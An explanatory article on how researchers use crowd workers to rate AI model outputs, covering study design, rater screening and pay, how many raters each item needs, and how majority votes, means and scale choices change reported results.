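# Crowdsourced rating of AI model outputs: how many raters, how to combine their ratings, and how to detect careless ones

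## How does a rating job on a crowd platform work?

Crowdsourced rating is the practice of paying people over the internet to judge small pieces of material, one at a time. AI developers and researchers use it when no automatic test will do, such as to learn whether a model's answer is helpful or which of two replies a reader would prefer. Raters work on their own computers, usually know little about the model, and may spend less than half an hour on a study. Researchers therefore usually show each output to several people, combine their ratings, and look for signs that someone clicked through without reading.

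An item is one thing to judge, such as a single model response, a pair of responses or a whole conversation. A rater, called an annotator or crowdworker in many papers, is a person who judges items. A rating is one rater's answer to one question about one item. A study with N items and K raters per item collects N × K ratings for each question. For example, 200 responses with five raters each produce 1,000 ratings, or 3,000 if each rater answers three questions per response. Each rating costs money, so a larger K means a smaller N unless the budget grows.

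Some jobs produce output ratings, which are judgments of something a model wrote. Researchers report these ratings as their results, such as the finding that raters called 70% of a model's responses helpful. Other jobs produce reference labels, which are the answers counted as correct in a benchmark. For example, several people might mark each forum comment as toxic or harmless. A researcher then merges their answers into one label per comment and scores models by how often they match these labels.

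Creating reference labels for a benchmark and rating model outputs can look identical to the rater, but mistakes have different consequences. A wrong reference label stays in the benchmark and counts against every model that gets the item right. In a study of outputs, mistakes in different directions partly cancel out over hundreds of items, but mistakes in the same direction do not. Much of the research on how many raters an item needs concerns reference labels, so its recommendations do not automatically apply to output ratings.

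Two studies show the choices that a rating job involves. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, tested GopherCite, a DeepMind language model that answers a question and supports its answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, asked how well crowd workers can judge retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and writes an answer from them.

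### Choosing the items and the question

A job starts with a sample of outputs, and the results apply only to what the sample covers. Menick and colleagues drew questions from two public collections. The first was Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. They removed all those that overlapped with the training data, which left 307. The second was ELI5, a set of requests for explanations posted on Reddit. They kept questions whose top human answer contained a link, then drew 150 of these at random. They acknowledge that the link requirement made the questions better posed and the human answers better than usual.

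Raters could also skip questions. To compare all models on the same questions, the researchers reported only those for which every model had a rated answer, which left 115 of the 307 and 121 of the 150. If raters tended to skip harder questions, the published scores are too high for every system.

Gienapp and colleagues started from 65 search topics. Each topic had six responses of about 250 words, three by freelance writers and three by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They paired every response with every other response on the same topic, which gave 15 pairs per topic, and also showed 377 of the pairs in reverse order. That made 1,352 items, each a pair.

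The question and its instructions determine what the ratings mean. GopherCite's raters judged answers that came with quotes. They ticked one box if an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and another if it was supported, meaning that the quote alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The instructions told them not to look anything up and to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. A high score therefore shows that the quotes support the answers, but not necessarily that the answers are true.

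On TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out false answers, the models' answers often counted as supported and plausible but rarely as truthful. For that test, Menick and colleagues changed the rating task to show trusted correct and incorrect answers beside the model's, so that raters could spot a misconception without doing their own research.

Gienapp and colleagues asked workers seven plain questions about quality, including which response was easier to follow, which covered more aspects of the topic, and which went into more detail. The last question was which response was better overall. The researchers left out factual correctness because checking it would have meant comparing each response closely with its sources. That is a sensible limit for a task of this length, but a fluent response with errors could still be rated better.

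### Choosing the answer format

Most rating jobs use one of a few formats. Answers to a yes/no question can be reported as a percentage, which is easy to understand, but each rater must decide where "no" turns into "yes". In a category question, raters choose from unordered types, such as kinds of error in a response. A scale, often from 1 to 5, records degrees, but one person's 4 may be another's 3.

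In pairwise choice, the rater picks the better of two outputs. Raters don't need a common standard because they compare the outputs with each other, but their choices alone can't show whether either output is good. Pairwise choice also becomes expensive as the number of responses grows, because six responses make 15 possible pairs and ten make 45.

Researchers can mix formats, as DeepMind did by following the two yes/no judgments with a pairwise preference. They also have to decide how to handle ties. Menick and colleagues let raters mark two answers as equally good or equally bad, or say they were unsure. In comparisons with human answers, they counted a tie as half a point for each side. Gienapp and colleagues allowed a neutral answer on six of their questions but forced a choice on overall quality.

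### Finding raters and giving them work

Platforms let a researcher restrict who may take part. DeepMind's raters all lived in the UK, spoke English as a first language and held at least an undergraduate degree. Gienapp and colleagues recruited 420 people on Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants. Each had to speak English as their primary language, live in a country where English is an official language, have completed at least 500 tasks, and have an approval rate (the share of past submissions that clients accepted) above 99%.

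Many researchers add a test. Menick and colleagues gave every rater four easy examples at the start of each new experiment, then revealed the right answers with an explanation, so that the test doubled as training. They discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right. About 85% passed. (Sentinel items, whose answers the researcher already knows, serve a similar purpose when researchers scatter them through the job itself.)

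For their training data and some of their evaluations, they wanted raters who had shown more than basic comprehension. They had 100 crowd workers judge 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and kept the 24 who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time, excluding ties. Three more rounds brought this group of "super raters" to 113. This filter suits a judgment with a written definition, such as "supported", but is less suitable for asking which answer a person prefers, because it then selects people who share the researchers' taste.

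The number of ratings per example depended on the screening. The researchers assigned three raters to each example when they used the vetted group and six when they used the wider pool, because they expected to discard some of the wider pool's data. With a pass rate of 85%, six raters leave about five usable ratings on average, and more than 99% of examples keep at least three if failures are random.

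Random order helps because raters may favor whichever answer comes first, and may tire or learn as they go. Gienapp and colleagues built questionnaires of 15 randomly drawn pairs, balanced them for length, and gave each to five workers. They checked for order effects and found that workers agreed about as well on the first seven pairs as on the rest, and about as well whichever response came first.

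### Paying, filtering and combining

Researchers commonly pay a flat sum per task, which rewards speed. In the RAG study, workers earned $5.50 per questionnaire and took 25 minutes on average, which comes to $13.20 an hour. They spent an average of 100 seconds on each pair, which is fast even for a careful worker who has to read two responses of roughly 240 words each and answer seven questions about them.

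The researchers rejected any questionnaire completed in less than ten minutes and had other workers redo it. They estimated that this minimum allowed 20 seconds per text, enough for a fast reader to read half of it. Such a low minimum catches people who barely read but misses those who skim. DeepMind checked its raters differently, by requiring them to justify each preference in at least seven words.

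The last step combines each item's ratings into one result. Menick and colleagues took the majority vote, the answer that more than half of an item's raters gave. They counted a tie on whether an answer was supported and plausible as a "no". Ties are possible when an item has an even number of usable ratings, which, under the same assumption of random failures, would happen for about 56% of the examples that went to six raters. Counting ties as "no" errs against the model, which is the cautious choice for a developer testing its own system.

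Gienapp and colleagues instead used a weighted vote, in which the votes of workers with higher estimated competence count for more. The estimates come from MACE, a statistical method that uses the pattern of everyone's answers and needs no known correct answers. Other researchers take the mean rating.

### How reliable the results were

GopherCite's best versions gave answers that raters found both plausible and supported for 80% of the factual questions, with a margin of 6.1 percentage points either way, and for 67% of the requests for explanation, with a margin of 7. These are 90% confidence intervals, and for the factual questions the calculation is

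1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 115) ≈ 0.061

where 115 is the number of questions. The number of raters per question appears nowhere in it. More raters could have made each verdict steadier, but by this formula only more questions would have narrowed the margin.

The RAG study also measured how much its raters agreed, mainly using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Averaged over the seven questions, alpha was only 0.19. It was highest, at 0.28, for the two questions about how much of the topic a response covered and in how much detail, and lowest, at 0.11, for consistency of writing style. Alpha for overall quality was 0.17, so raters agreed no more about which response was better overall than they did on average across the questions.

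Gienapp and colleagues traced the low figure to two causes, one of which was weak workers. When they removed roughly the bottom quarter of workers by estimated competence, keeping at least three ratings for every pair, alpha rose to 0.41. Part of that gain comes from the method. MACE infers competence largely from how well a worker's answers fit with other workers' answers, so removing the lowest scorers raises agreement even if their answers were right.

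The other cause of disagreement was the items themselves. In 290 of the 1,352 pairs, the five workers failed to reach a majority on most of the questions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs themselves, and their agreement was little better than chance, with an alpha of 0.03. The responses were probably too alike to rank, so it would have been a mistake to blame the disagreement on careless workers. Setting such pairs aside as well raised alpha to 0.48.

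In a smaller trial to compare formats, five workers rated each of 47 single responses on four-point scales. After the same correction for competence, alpha was 0.21, about half the figure for pairs. This was one trial on few items, but the difference is big enough to take seriously when raters have no shared idea of what a "somewhat detailed" answer looks like.

The pairwise study cost $3,672.54 for 47,320 ratings, including pilots, platform fees and tax. The researchers put the price at about 6 cents per rating, or 30 cents for the five that make up one combined label. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, produced 10,556 judgments for $44.70, less than half a cent each. Because the model was far cheaper, the researchers' case for using the crowd depends on quality.

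GPT-4o was fairly consistent with itself on most questions when the prompt or the order of the responses changed, but its agreement with the combined human labels never exceeded an alpha of 0.16. Its answers to the seven questions were also closely correlated, which suggests that it formed one general preference per pair and applied it to every question. The crowd's answers varied more from question to question.

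The comparison has limits. The human raters often disagreed with one another, so a mismatch with their labels is not always the model's error. GPT-4o also wrote half of the responses it judged. It is a 2024 model and was tested without worked examples in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models judge.

### Where raters work now

Most of the older research on crowd rating used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon promoted as a way to break large projects into "microtasks" and pay for each one separately. It opened in 2005 and at one point had more than 500,000 registered workers (Kauffman, 2026, *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*). It closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*).

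The marketplace gave clients a lot of power over workers. Krista Pawloski, who worked there from 2008, recalls in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that a client could deny that someone had done a job and refuse to pay, with no repercussions. Kauffman, another former worker, describes mass rejections of finished work and suspensions by faulty algorithms. Researchers who screen raters by approval rate rely on earlier clients' decisions, so they can exclude good raters whose work was unfairly rejected.

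Pawloski names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific among the competitors that had been taking Mechanical Turk's business. On a research platform such as Prolific, the researcher sets the entry rules and writes the task, much as on Mechanical Turk. Companies such as Telus instead supply a managed workforce, meaning they hire the raters, assign the tasks and monitor the work for a client.

There is also a market for experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that find programmers, lawyers and investment bankers to train AI models, sometimes for $150 an hour or more. An old finding about how carefully Mechanical Turk workers read their tasks may not hold for any of these groups.

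Pay for ordinary data work is much lower. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour in a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers. A union helped run the survey and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. Many respondents also worked for managed vendors rather than on research platforms. Still, several complaints concern the conditions under which people produce ratings.

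Time is the most direct of them. Of the 69% whose employers set an estimated time per task, more than half said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described getting five minutes' pay to check a video that could run for three hours. Someone in that position can work unpaid or judge the video without watching it all, so hasty ratings can come from people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

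Quality measures were the other common complaint. Of the raters surveyed, 86% found the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear, and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. A rater who can lose work over an unexplained score has a reason to give the answer they think the client wants. The survey did not test whether raters do this, but it would make their answers more similar and inflate the measured agreement.

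Training was also inconsistent. About 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately prepared for. AWU-CWA and TechEquity add that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters of its Gemini models to skip specialized responses outside their expertise, and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Unless the rater leaves a note, such a rating looks the same in the data as one from a specialist.

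## Why are three to five raters per item so common?

DeepMind assigned three vetted raters to each GopherCite example, and the RAG study gave each pair of responses to five workers. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three expert reviewers passed or failed each piece of AI-generated research on three criteria, and two matching votes decided each verdict. The Stanford Toxicity dataset, which provides reference labels, has five ratings for each of its 107,620 items. However, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common metrics.

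The convention owes something to one influential study, and something to arithmetic that assumes raters make their mistakes separately.

### The study behind the number

Researchers often justify using several raters by citing *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008). For example, *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) cites it for the idea that several workers can simulate an expert.

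Snow and colleagues asked whether Mechanical Turk workers could replace the experts who usually labeled text for language research. They chose five tasks that experts had already done and collected ten ratings for every item to see how quality changed as they combined more ratings.

In two of the tasks, workers gave numerical scores, which the researchers averaged. One task was to score 100 news headlines for emotion, and the other was to score 30 pairs of words for similarity. On word similarity, the mean of ten workers' scores had a correlation of 0.952 with published reference scores. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.) An earlier study with ten participants had found a correlation of 0.958.

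In the other three tasks, workers chose between answers, and the researchers took the majority vote, breaking ties at random. Workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, which of two events happened first, and which of three meanings the word "president" had in a passage. The majority vote of ten workers matched the expert label on 89.7%, 94% and 99.4% of items respectively. In the "president" task, the vote differed from the expert label on one of 177 passages. The expert label wrongly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers chose the correct meaning.

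All 21,690 ratings cost $25.82, or about a tenth of a cent each. The RAG study paid roughly fifty times as much per rating.

The well-known figure of four raters comes only from the headline task. Six experts had scored each headline from 0 to 100 for six emotions, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive it was overall. Snow and colleagues measured how well one expert's scores correlated with the average of the other five. They then averaged the scores of two workers, three workers and so on, and looked for the smallest group whose average correlated with the experts' scores at least as well as a single expert's did.

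| Scale | One expert | Mean of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Negative to positive | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | more than 10 |
| All seven together | 0.603 | 0.694 | 4 |

With four raters per item, the correlation averaged over all seven scales first exceeded the expert figure, by 0.613 to 0.603. No individual scale needed exactly four. Matching an expert was also a low standard for anger and surprise, because the experts themselves agreed poorly about them.

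The figure describes averaged scores on a 100-point or 200-point scale, so it doesn't apply to votes. In a yes/no vote with random tie-breaking, four raters are exactly as accurate as three, as Snow and colleagues point out in a footnote about even numbers of raters.

Even within this study, the number of raters needed depended on how the ratings were used. On five of the seven scales, a simple emotion-recognition program performed better when trained on one worker's rating per headline than when trained on a single expert's ratings. The researchers suggested that a single expert's bias affects the whole training set, while single ratings from many workers mix different biases.

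### What extra raters add to a vote

For a yes/no item with a right answer, probability theory gives the accuracy of a vote directly. Suppose that each rater is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Three raters are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula, which for an odd number of raters K is

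P(majority right) = Σ C(K, i) × p^(K − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to (K − 1)/2

where p is each rater's accuracy, i is the number of raters who are wrong, and C(K, i) is the number of ways to pick those i raters from K. It gives these results:

| Accuracy of each rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 7 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
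| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Three raters are plenty when each is right 90% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, it takes 15 raters for the majority vote to reach 95% accuracy, and at 60%, even a majority vote of seven is wrong on more than a quarter of items. A researcher therefore needs a rough estimate of how accurate one rater is to choose the number of raters, and can get it from a small pilot on items with trusted answers.

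The upper rows of the table illustrate a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with group size, counting only odd sizes, and approaches 1.

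In the bottom row, each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger group is more likely to produce a wrong majority. This can happen on items that invite a common misconception, such as a fluent false statement that most people believe.

A good average doesn't rule this out. Suppose raters are 80% accurate on three quarters of the items and 40% accurate on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%. A majority vote of five raters is now right on 79% of items instead of 84%. Accuracy peaks at about 80% with 11 raters, then falls toward 75% as more are added, because the majority is increasingly likely to be wrong on the difficult quarter. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that, as the number of voters grows, the error rate of the vote approaches the share of cases in which voters are more likely to be wrong than right.

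When raters differ in accuracy, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best rater alone. If three raters have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time. Sheng and colleagues show that the vote is more accurate than the best rater when the three accuracies are closer together. Researchers rarely know in advance who the best rater is, so this is a weak argument against voting, but it is a good reason to screen raters before adding more.

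### What extra raters add to a mean

Averaged scores need a different measure because there may be no right answer to compare the average with. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between the items rather than from who happened to rate them. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.3, 30% of the variation reflects the items and 70% is noise.

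Averaging leaves the part due to the items unchanged and divides the noise by the number of raters. With five raters, the noise shrinks from 0.7 to 0.14, and the reliability of the mean is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14) = 0.68. In general, if ρ is the reliability of a single rating, the mean of K ratings has reliability

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists developed to predict how much lengthening a test improves its reliability. If a single rater's reliability is 0.3, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.56, five raters 0.68 and ten raters 0.81.

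The formula also accounts for much of the variation between emotions in how many workers Snow and colleagues needed to match an expert. If the errors are independent, the correlation between a mean of K ratings and an outside standard is the single-rater correlation multiplied by √(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)). The published correlations for one worker and for ten therefore determine ρ, which is about 0.37 for anger but only 0.07 for surprise. With those values, the formula predicts that anger needs two workers and surprise about eight, close to the two and nine that Snow and colleagues found. It predicts around 15 for fear, so the workers could probably have matched an expert on fear too if the study had not stopped at ten.

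Experts can be unreliable raters too. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior diabetes clinicians judged 288 answers to questions about patients' glucose readings. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote half the answers and clinicians wrote the rest. Three of the six scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told who had written it.

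For the overall score, reliability was 0.272 for one clinician and 0.529 for the mean of three. Both figures come from the same estimates of signal and noise, so their exact fit to the Spearman–Brown formula isn't evidence for it. For clinical accuracy, reliability was only 0.087 for one clinician and 0.223 for the mean of three. By the formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common target, would take 11 clinicians per answer for the overall score and 42 for clinical accuracy.

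Reliability also depends on how much the items differ. The overall score had a single-rater reliability of 0.272 for the full set, but only 0.154 among the AI answers alone. In the full set, raters could also pick up the difference between the AI answers and the others, which scored 0.78 points lower on average. Guo and colleagues measured that gap quite precisely (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.87), even though three clinicians gave only a rough score for any one answer. A study that reports averages over many outputs can therefore use fewer raters per item than one that ranks individual outputs.

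### Why shared errors limit the gain

Raters can make the same mistake without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared ways of thinking and shared surroundings as common causes that make votes correlate. In a rating job, everyone reads the same response and follows the same instructions. GopherCite's raters had to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, so an error on a Wikipedia page would have misled all of them, however many there were.

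Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of sources with related errors is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If γ is the correlation between two raters' errors on the same item, the effective number of raters is

K / (1 + (K − 1)γ)

At a correlation of γ = 0.2, five raters are equivalent to 5 / 1.8 ≈ 2.8 independent ones, and ten to about 3.6. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/γ, which is five here. *Odds Law* notes that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

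This formula describes how much a mean or a share of votes varies around its expected value. It doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on whether the shared errors are strong enough to lead most raters to the wrong answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine AI models acting as judges. The average correlation (γ) was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the first five judges supplied 90% of that. On two of the three datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Human raters may well share fewer errors than language models do, so 0.39 shouldn't be used for them. A researcher can estimate γ for human raters only on items with trusted answers, because errors can't be identified without them.

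The Spearman–Brown formula does not detect this problem. If every rater prefers longer responses, their scores will agree more, and the formula will treat that agreement as a real difference between the items. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from the Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable. Adding raters can bring the reliability of a mean close to 1 without reducing its bias. Better instructions, a more varied group of raters or a random presentation order would do more to reduce such a bias than a sixth or seventh similar rater.

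### Cost, ties and spare ratings

Diminishing returns are the best practical argument for a small number of raters. If independent raters who are each right 70% of the time judge 1,000 yes/no items at the RAG study's price of 6 cents per rating, adding two raters per item costs $120. Going from one rater to three corrects about 84 verdicts, from three to five another 53, and from five to seven another 37. Going from 13 to 15 corrects only about 12. If raters share errors, the later gains would typically be even smaller.

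The preference for three or five raters over four comes from voting. An odd number of yes/no votes can't tie, and if ties are broken at random, adding a fourth vote to three doesn't improve accuracy. This reasoning doesn't apply when ratings are averaged. In the example above, a fourth rater raises the reliability of the mean from 0.56 to 0.63. Odd numbers also don't rule out ties when there are three or more options, since three raters can pick three different answers.

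Researchers also want spare ratings, as DeepMind did with its wider pool. At that pool's 15% failure rate, an item sent to three raters would have only a 61% chance of keeping all three ratings, while an item sent to five would have a 97% chance of keeping at least three.

*How many crowdsourced workers should a requester hire?*, which reports experiments on Mechanical Turk, notes that extra workers may cancel out one another's biases but are also likely to include some who do poor work. Which effect is larger depends on the pool and the screening, so adding raters from an unscreened pool won't always improve the ratings.

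### Stopping once raters agree

A fixed number of raters wastes money on easy items. If the first two of three raters agree, the third can't change the result. Lin and colleagues describe asking two workers and bringing in a third only if they disagree. With independent raters who are each right 70% of the time, the first two disagree on 42% of items, so this method takes an average of 2.42 ratings per item, and the results are exactly the same as with three. With five raters, the researcher can stop as soon as three agree, which takes an average of 3.9 ratings at the same accuracy.

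Another rule is to continue until one answer leads by a set margin. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, work out its accuracy and cost. With a required lead of two, voting stops at 2–0, 3–1, 4–2 and so on. Each vote moves the lead one step toward the right answer or one step away, which is the same mathematics as a gambler who keeps betting until they either win or lose a set amount. If φ is the odds that one rater is right, p / (1 − p), and δ is the required lead, then

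P(right verdict) = φ^δ / (1 + φ^δ)

If raters are each right 70% of the time, collecting ratings until one verdict leads by two gives the right verdict 84.5% of the time, with an average of about 3.4 ratings per item. That is slightly more accurate than a fixed panel of five and uses about a third fewer ratings. Requiring a lead of three raises accuracy to 92.7%, with an average of 6.4 ratings, while a fixed panel of seven reaches only 87.4%. The rule does better because it collects fewer ratings on items where raters agree and more on those where they don't.

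Mechanical Turk once offered this rule as a standard option but later removed it. Practitioners had objected that a vote of 7–2 is less convincing than one of 6–1, although the lead is five in both cases. If every rater's accuracy were known and equal, the two results would be equally strong evidence. In practice, two dissenting votes suggest that the item is harder and that raters are less accurate on it, so the objection is partly right. In response, Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis propose a version of the rule that starts from a rough guess about accuracy and updates it as votes arrive.

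The creators of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, handled differences in difficulty another way. They used an initial sample of images to work out how much agreement each category needed, then required that level for the rest. This takes extra work at the start, but it allows different agreement requirements for confusing and obvious categories.

Stopping rules don't fix misleading items. If raters are right only 40% of the time on an item, stopping at a lead of two gives the right verdict 31% of the time, and stopping at a lead of three only 23%. The researcher also needs to set a maximum number of ratings, after which an expert takes over or the item counts as undecided. Collecting ratings in rounds also takes longer, although the first two can always run in parallel when the required lead is two.

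These rules work for choosing a label, but not for measuring how many people hold an opinion. Suppose 70% of all potential raters would call a response helpful. If the researcher stops collecting ratings once one answer leads by two and records the share of raters who said yes, that share will average 76%, because many items stop at 2–0 and count as unanimous. A study that will report means should give every item the same number of raters.

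## What does a majority vote report, and what does a mean report?

The rule for combining ratings can decide a study's headline result. Suppose five people judge each of 100 model responses, and exactly two of the five flag each response as harmful. By majority vote, 0% of the responses are harmful. The mean rating is 40%, because 200 of the 500 judgments were flags. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the majority-vote result can't tell that raters flagged anything.

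### What each rule estimates

*Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that the type of answer determines how researchers can combine ratings. With unordered categories, such as kinds of error, researchers can only count how many raters chose each one. When the answers have an order, such as a scale from "very poor" to "very good", researchers can also find the middle rating. An average makes sense only if the distances between answers are also meaningful.

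| Rule | Result for one item | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The answer that more than half of the raters gave, if there is one | The answer that more than half of all potential raters would give |
| Plurality, or mode | The answer that the most raters gave | The commonest answer among all potential raters |
| Median | The middle rating after sorting, or halfway between the middle two | The rating that splits all potential raters in half |
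| Mean | The sum of the ratings divided by K | The average rating that all potential raters would give |

Potential raters are all the people the study could have recruited under its recruitment rules. None of these ways of combining ratings estimates the truth directly, because most potential raters may be wrong.

For a yes/no question, if y of the K raters say yes, the mean is y / K. The majority vote rounds the mean to 0 or 1, and so does the median when K is odd. Rounding discards the margin, so a 3–2 result and a 5–0 result produce the same label. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) gives an example of two comments with the same plurality label, although raters lean much more clearly toward "toxic" on one of them.

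The lost margin matters when a benchmark tests whether models can predict human ratings. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to score such predictions. Accuracy measures whether the model's plurality answer matches the raters'. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between the model's share and the raters' share for every answer. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic. A model that predicts 60% and a model that predicts 100% both count as accurate, but total variation is 0 for the first and |1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4| = 0.8 for the second.

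### Majority rates change with the number of raters

Now suppose that every rating of every response has a 40% chance of being a flag. The expected results are:

| Raters per item | Responses flagged by majority | Mean share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 40% |
| 101 | 2% | 40% |

With one rater, the vote is that person's answer. As more people rate each response, the share who flag it settles near 40%, so it becomes rare for a majority to flag it.

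Majority rates are therefore not comparable between studies with different numbers of raters, but mean rates are if the studies use similar raters, items and questions, because adding raters doesn't change a mean's expected value.

Under majority vote, the number of raters can change which of two models looks worse. Suppose 40% of raters would flag any given response from model X, while for model Y, everyone would flag 30% of the responses and nobody would flag the rest. With five raters per response, the expected majority rates are 32% for X and 30% for Y. With seven raters, X's rate falls to 29% and Y's stays at 30%, so X looks safer. The expected mean rates are 40% for X and 30% for Y with either number of raters.

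A researcher who has the individual ratings can fix this by randomly sampling the larger study's ratings so that each response has as many as in the smaller study. In the opening example, where every response has two flags out of five, three randomly chosen ratings contain a majority of flags only if they include both. The chance of that is 3 in 10, so the same data would give an expected majority rate of 30% with three raters and 0% with five. This is a good reason to publish individual ratings rather than just the combined labels.

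Other thresholds have the same problem. If a response counts as harmful when any rater flags it, and each rater has a 5% chance of flagging it, its chance of being counted as harmful is 5% with one rater, 23% with five and 40% with ten.

Using a majority vote as the reference label also affects how well a model seems to agree with people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders, given the same texts and the same model answers. This would be expected if voting removes some individual mistakes. If a model is right on 90% of yes/no items, each person is right on 70%, and all errors are independent, the model agrees with one person 66% of the time and with the vote of three 73% of the time. Two people agree with each other only 58% of the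 time. Comparing the 73% with the 58% would exaggerate the model's advantage, so the paper's main analysis compares models with individual coders.

### Are the steps on a scale equal?

On a 1–5 scale, the rule for combining ratings can change which response ranks higher. For example, if response A gets ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, and response B gets 3 from all five raters, A has the higher mode and median (4 against 3), but B has the higher mean (3.0 against 2.8).

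Someone who cares about the two very bad ratings may prefer the mean here, because the median would still be 4 if those raters had given 3s. But the mean can hide disagreement. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) gives an example on a four-point scale where one judge disagrees (2) and another strongly agrees (4). Their average is 3, or "agree", which neither said. The paper concludes that combined and separate views are probably both useful in practice.

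A deeper problem is that averaging assumes equal steps between ratings, when a rater may see little difference between 3 and 4 but a big one between 1 and 2. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain that the numbers on such a rating scale are only ordered labels, and that 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same information as 1 to 5. With those labels, A's mean is 10 and B's is 7, so A wins. The mode and median favor A with either set of labels, because they depend only on counts and order.

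Less extreme spacing can also reverse this result. If the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are equal, A has the higher mean whenever the step from 3 to 4 is more than a third larger than each of them.

To check whether a ranking depends on the spacing, a researcher can calculate the share of ratings that were at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. On a 1–5 scale, the mean is 1 plus the sum of these four shares. If one response is ahead on some shares and behind on none, it has the higher mean under any spacing that keeps the order. A's shares are 60%, 60%, 60% and 0%, and B's are 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%. B is ahead on the first two and A on the third, so their ranking depends on the spacing. The same check works for two models if the researcher pools each model's ratings.

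Researchers have argued about averaging such scales for nearly a century. According to Syiem and Velloso, some hold that averages of ordered answers are never true measurements, while others find them reliable enough for ordinary statistics. The defense of averaging mostly concerns questionnaires that add up answers to several related questions. Researchers agree much more widely that it doesn't apply to a single question, and a rating job usually averages several people's answers to a single question.

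Syiem and Velloso cite work showing that methods that assume equal steps between ratings can produce false findings, miss real differences and even reverse the order of two groups. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a demonstration that these methods make it harder to detect real differences between systems. Researchers still usually assume equal steps. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a count in which 31 of 38 papers on generated text assumed equal steps and only one gave a reason.

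Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that averages can mislead even when the steps are equal, because raters have to round. Suppose a rater privately scores responses from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. Every response from model X deserves 3.1 and gets a 4. Half of model Y's responses deserve 2.9 and get a 3, and the other half deserve 3.9 and get a 4. Y is better on average (3.4 versus 3.1), but X has the higher mean rating (4 versus 3.5). This reversal can happen only if the true averages are less than one point apart. It should be uncommon when each model's responses vary widely in quality, because rounding then affects both models about equally.

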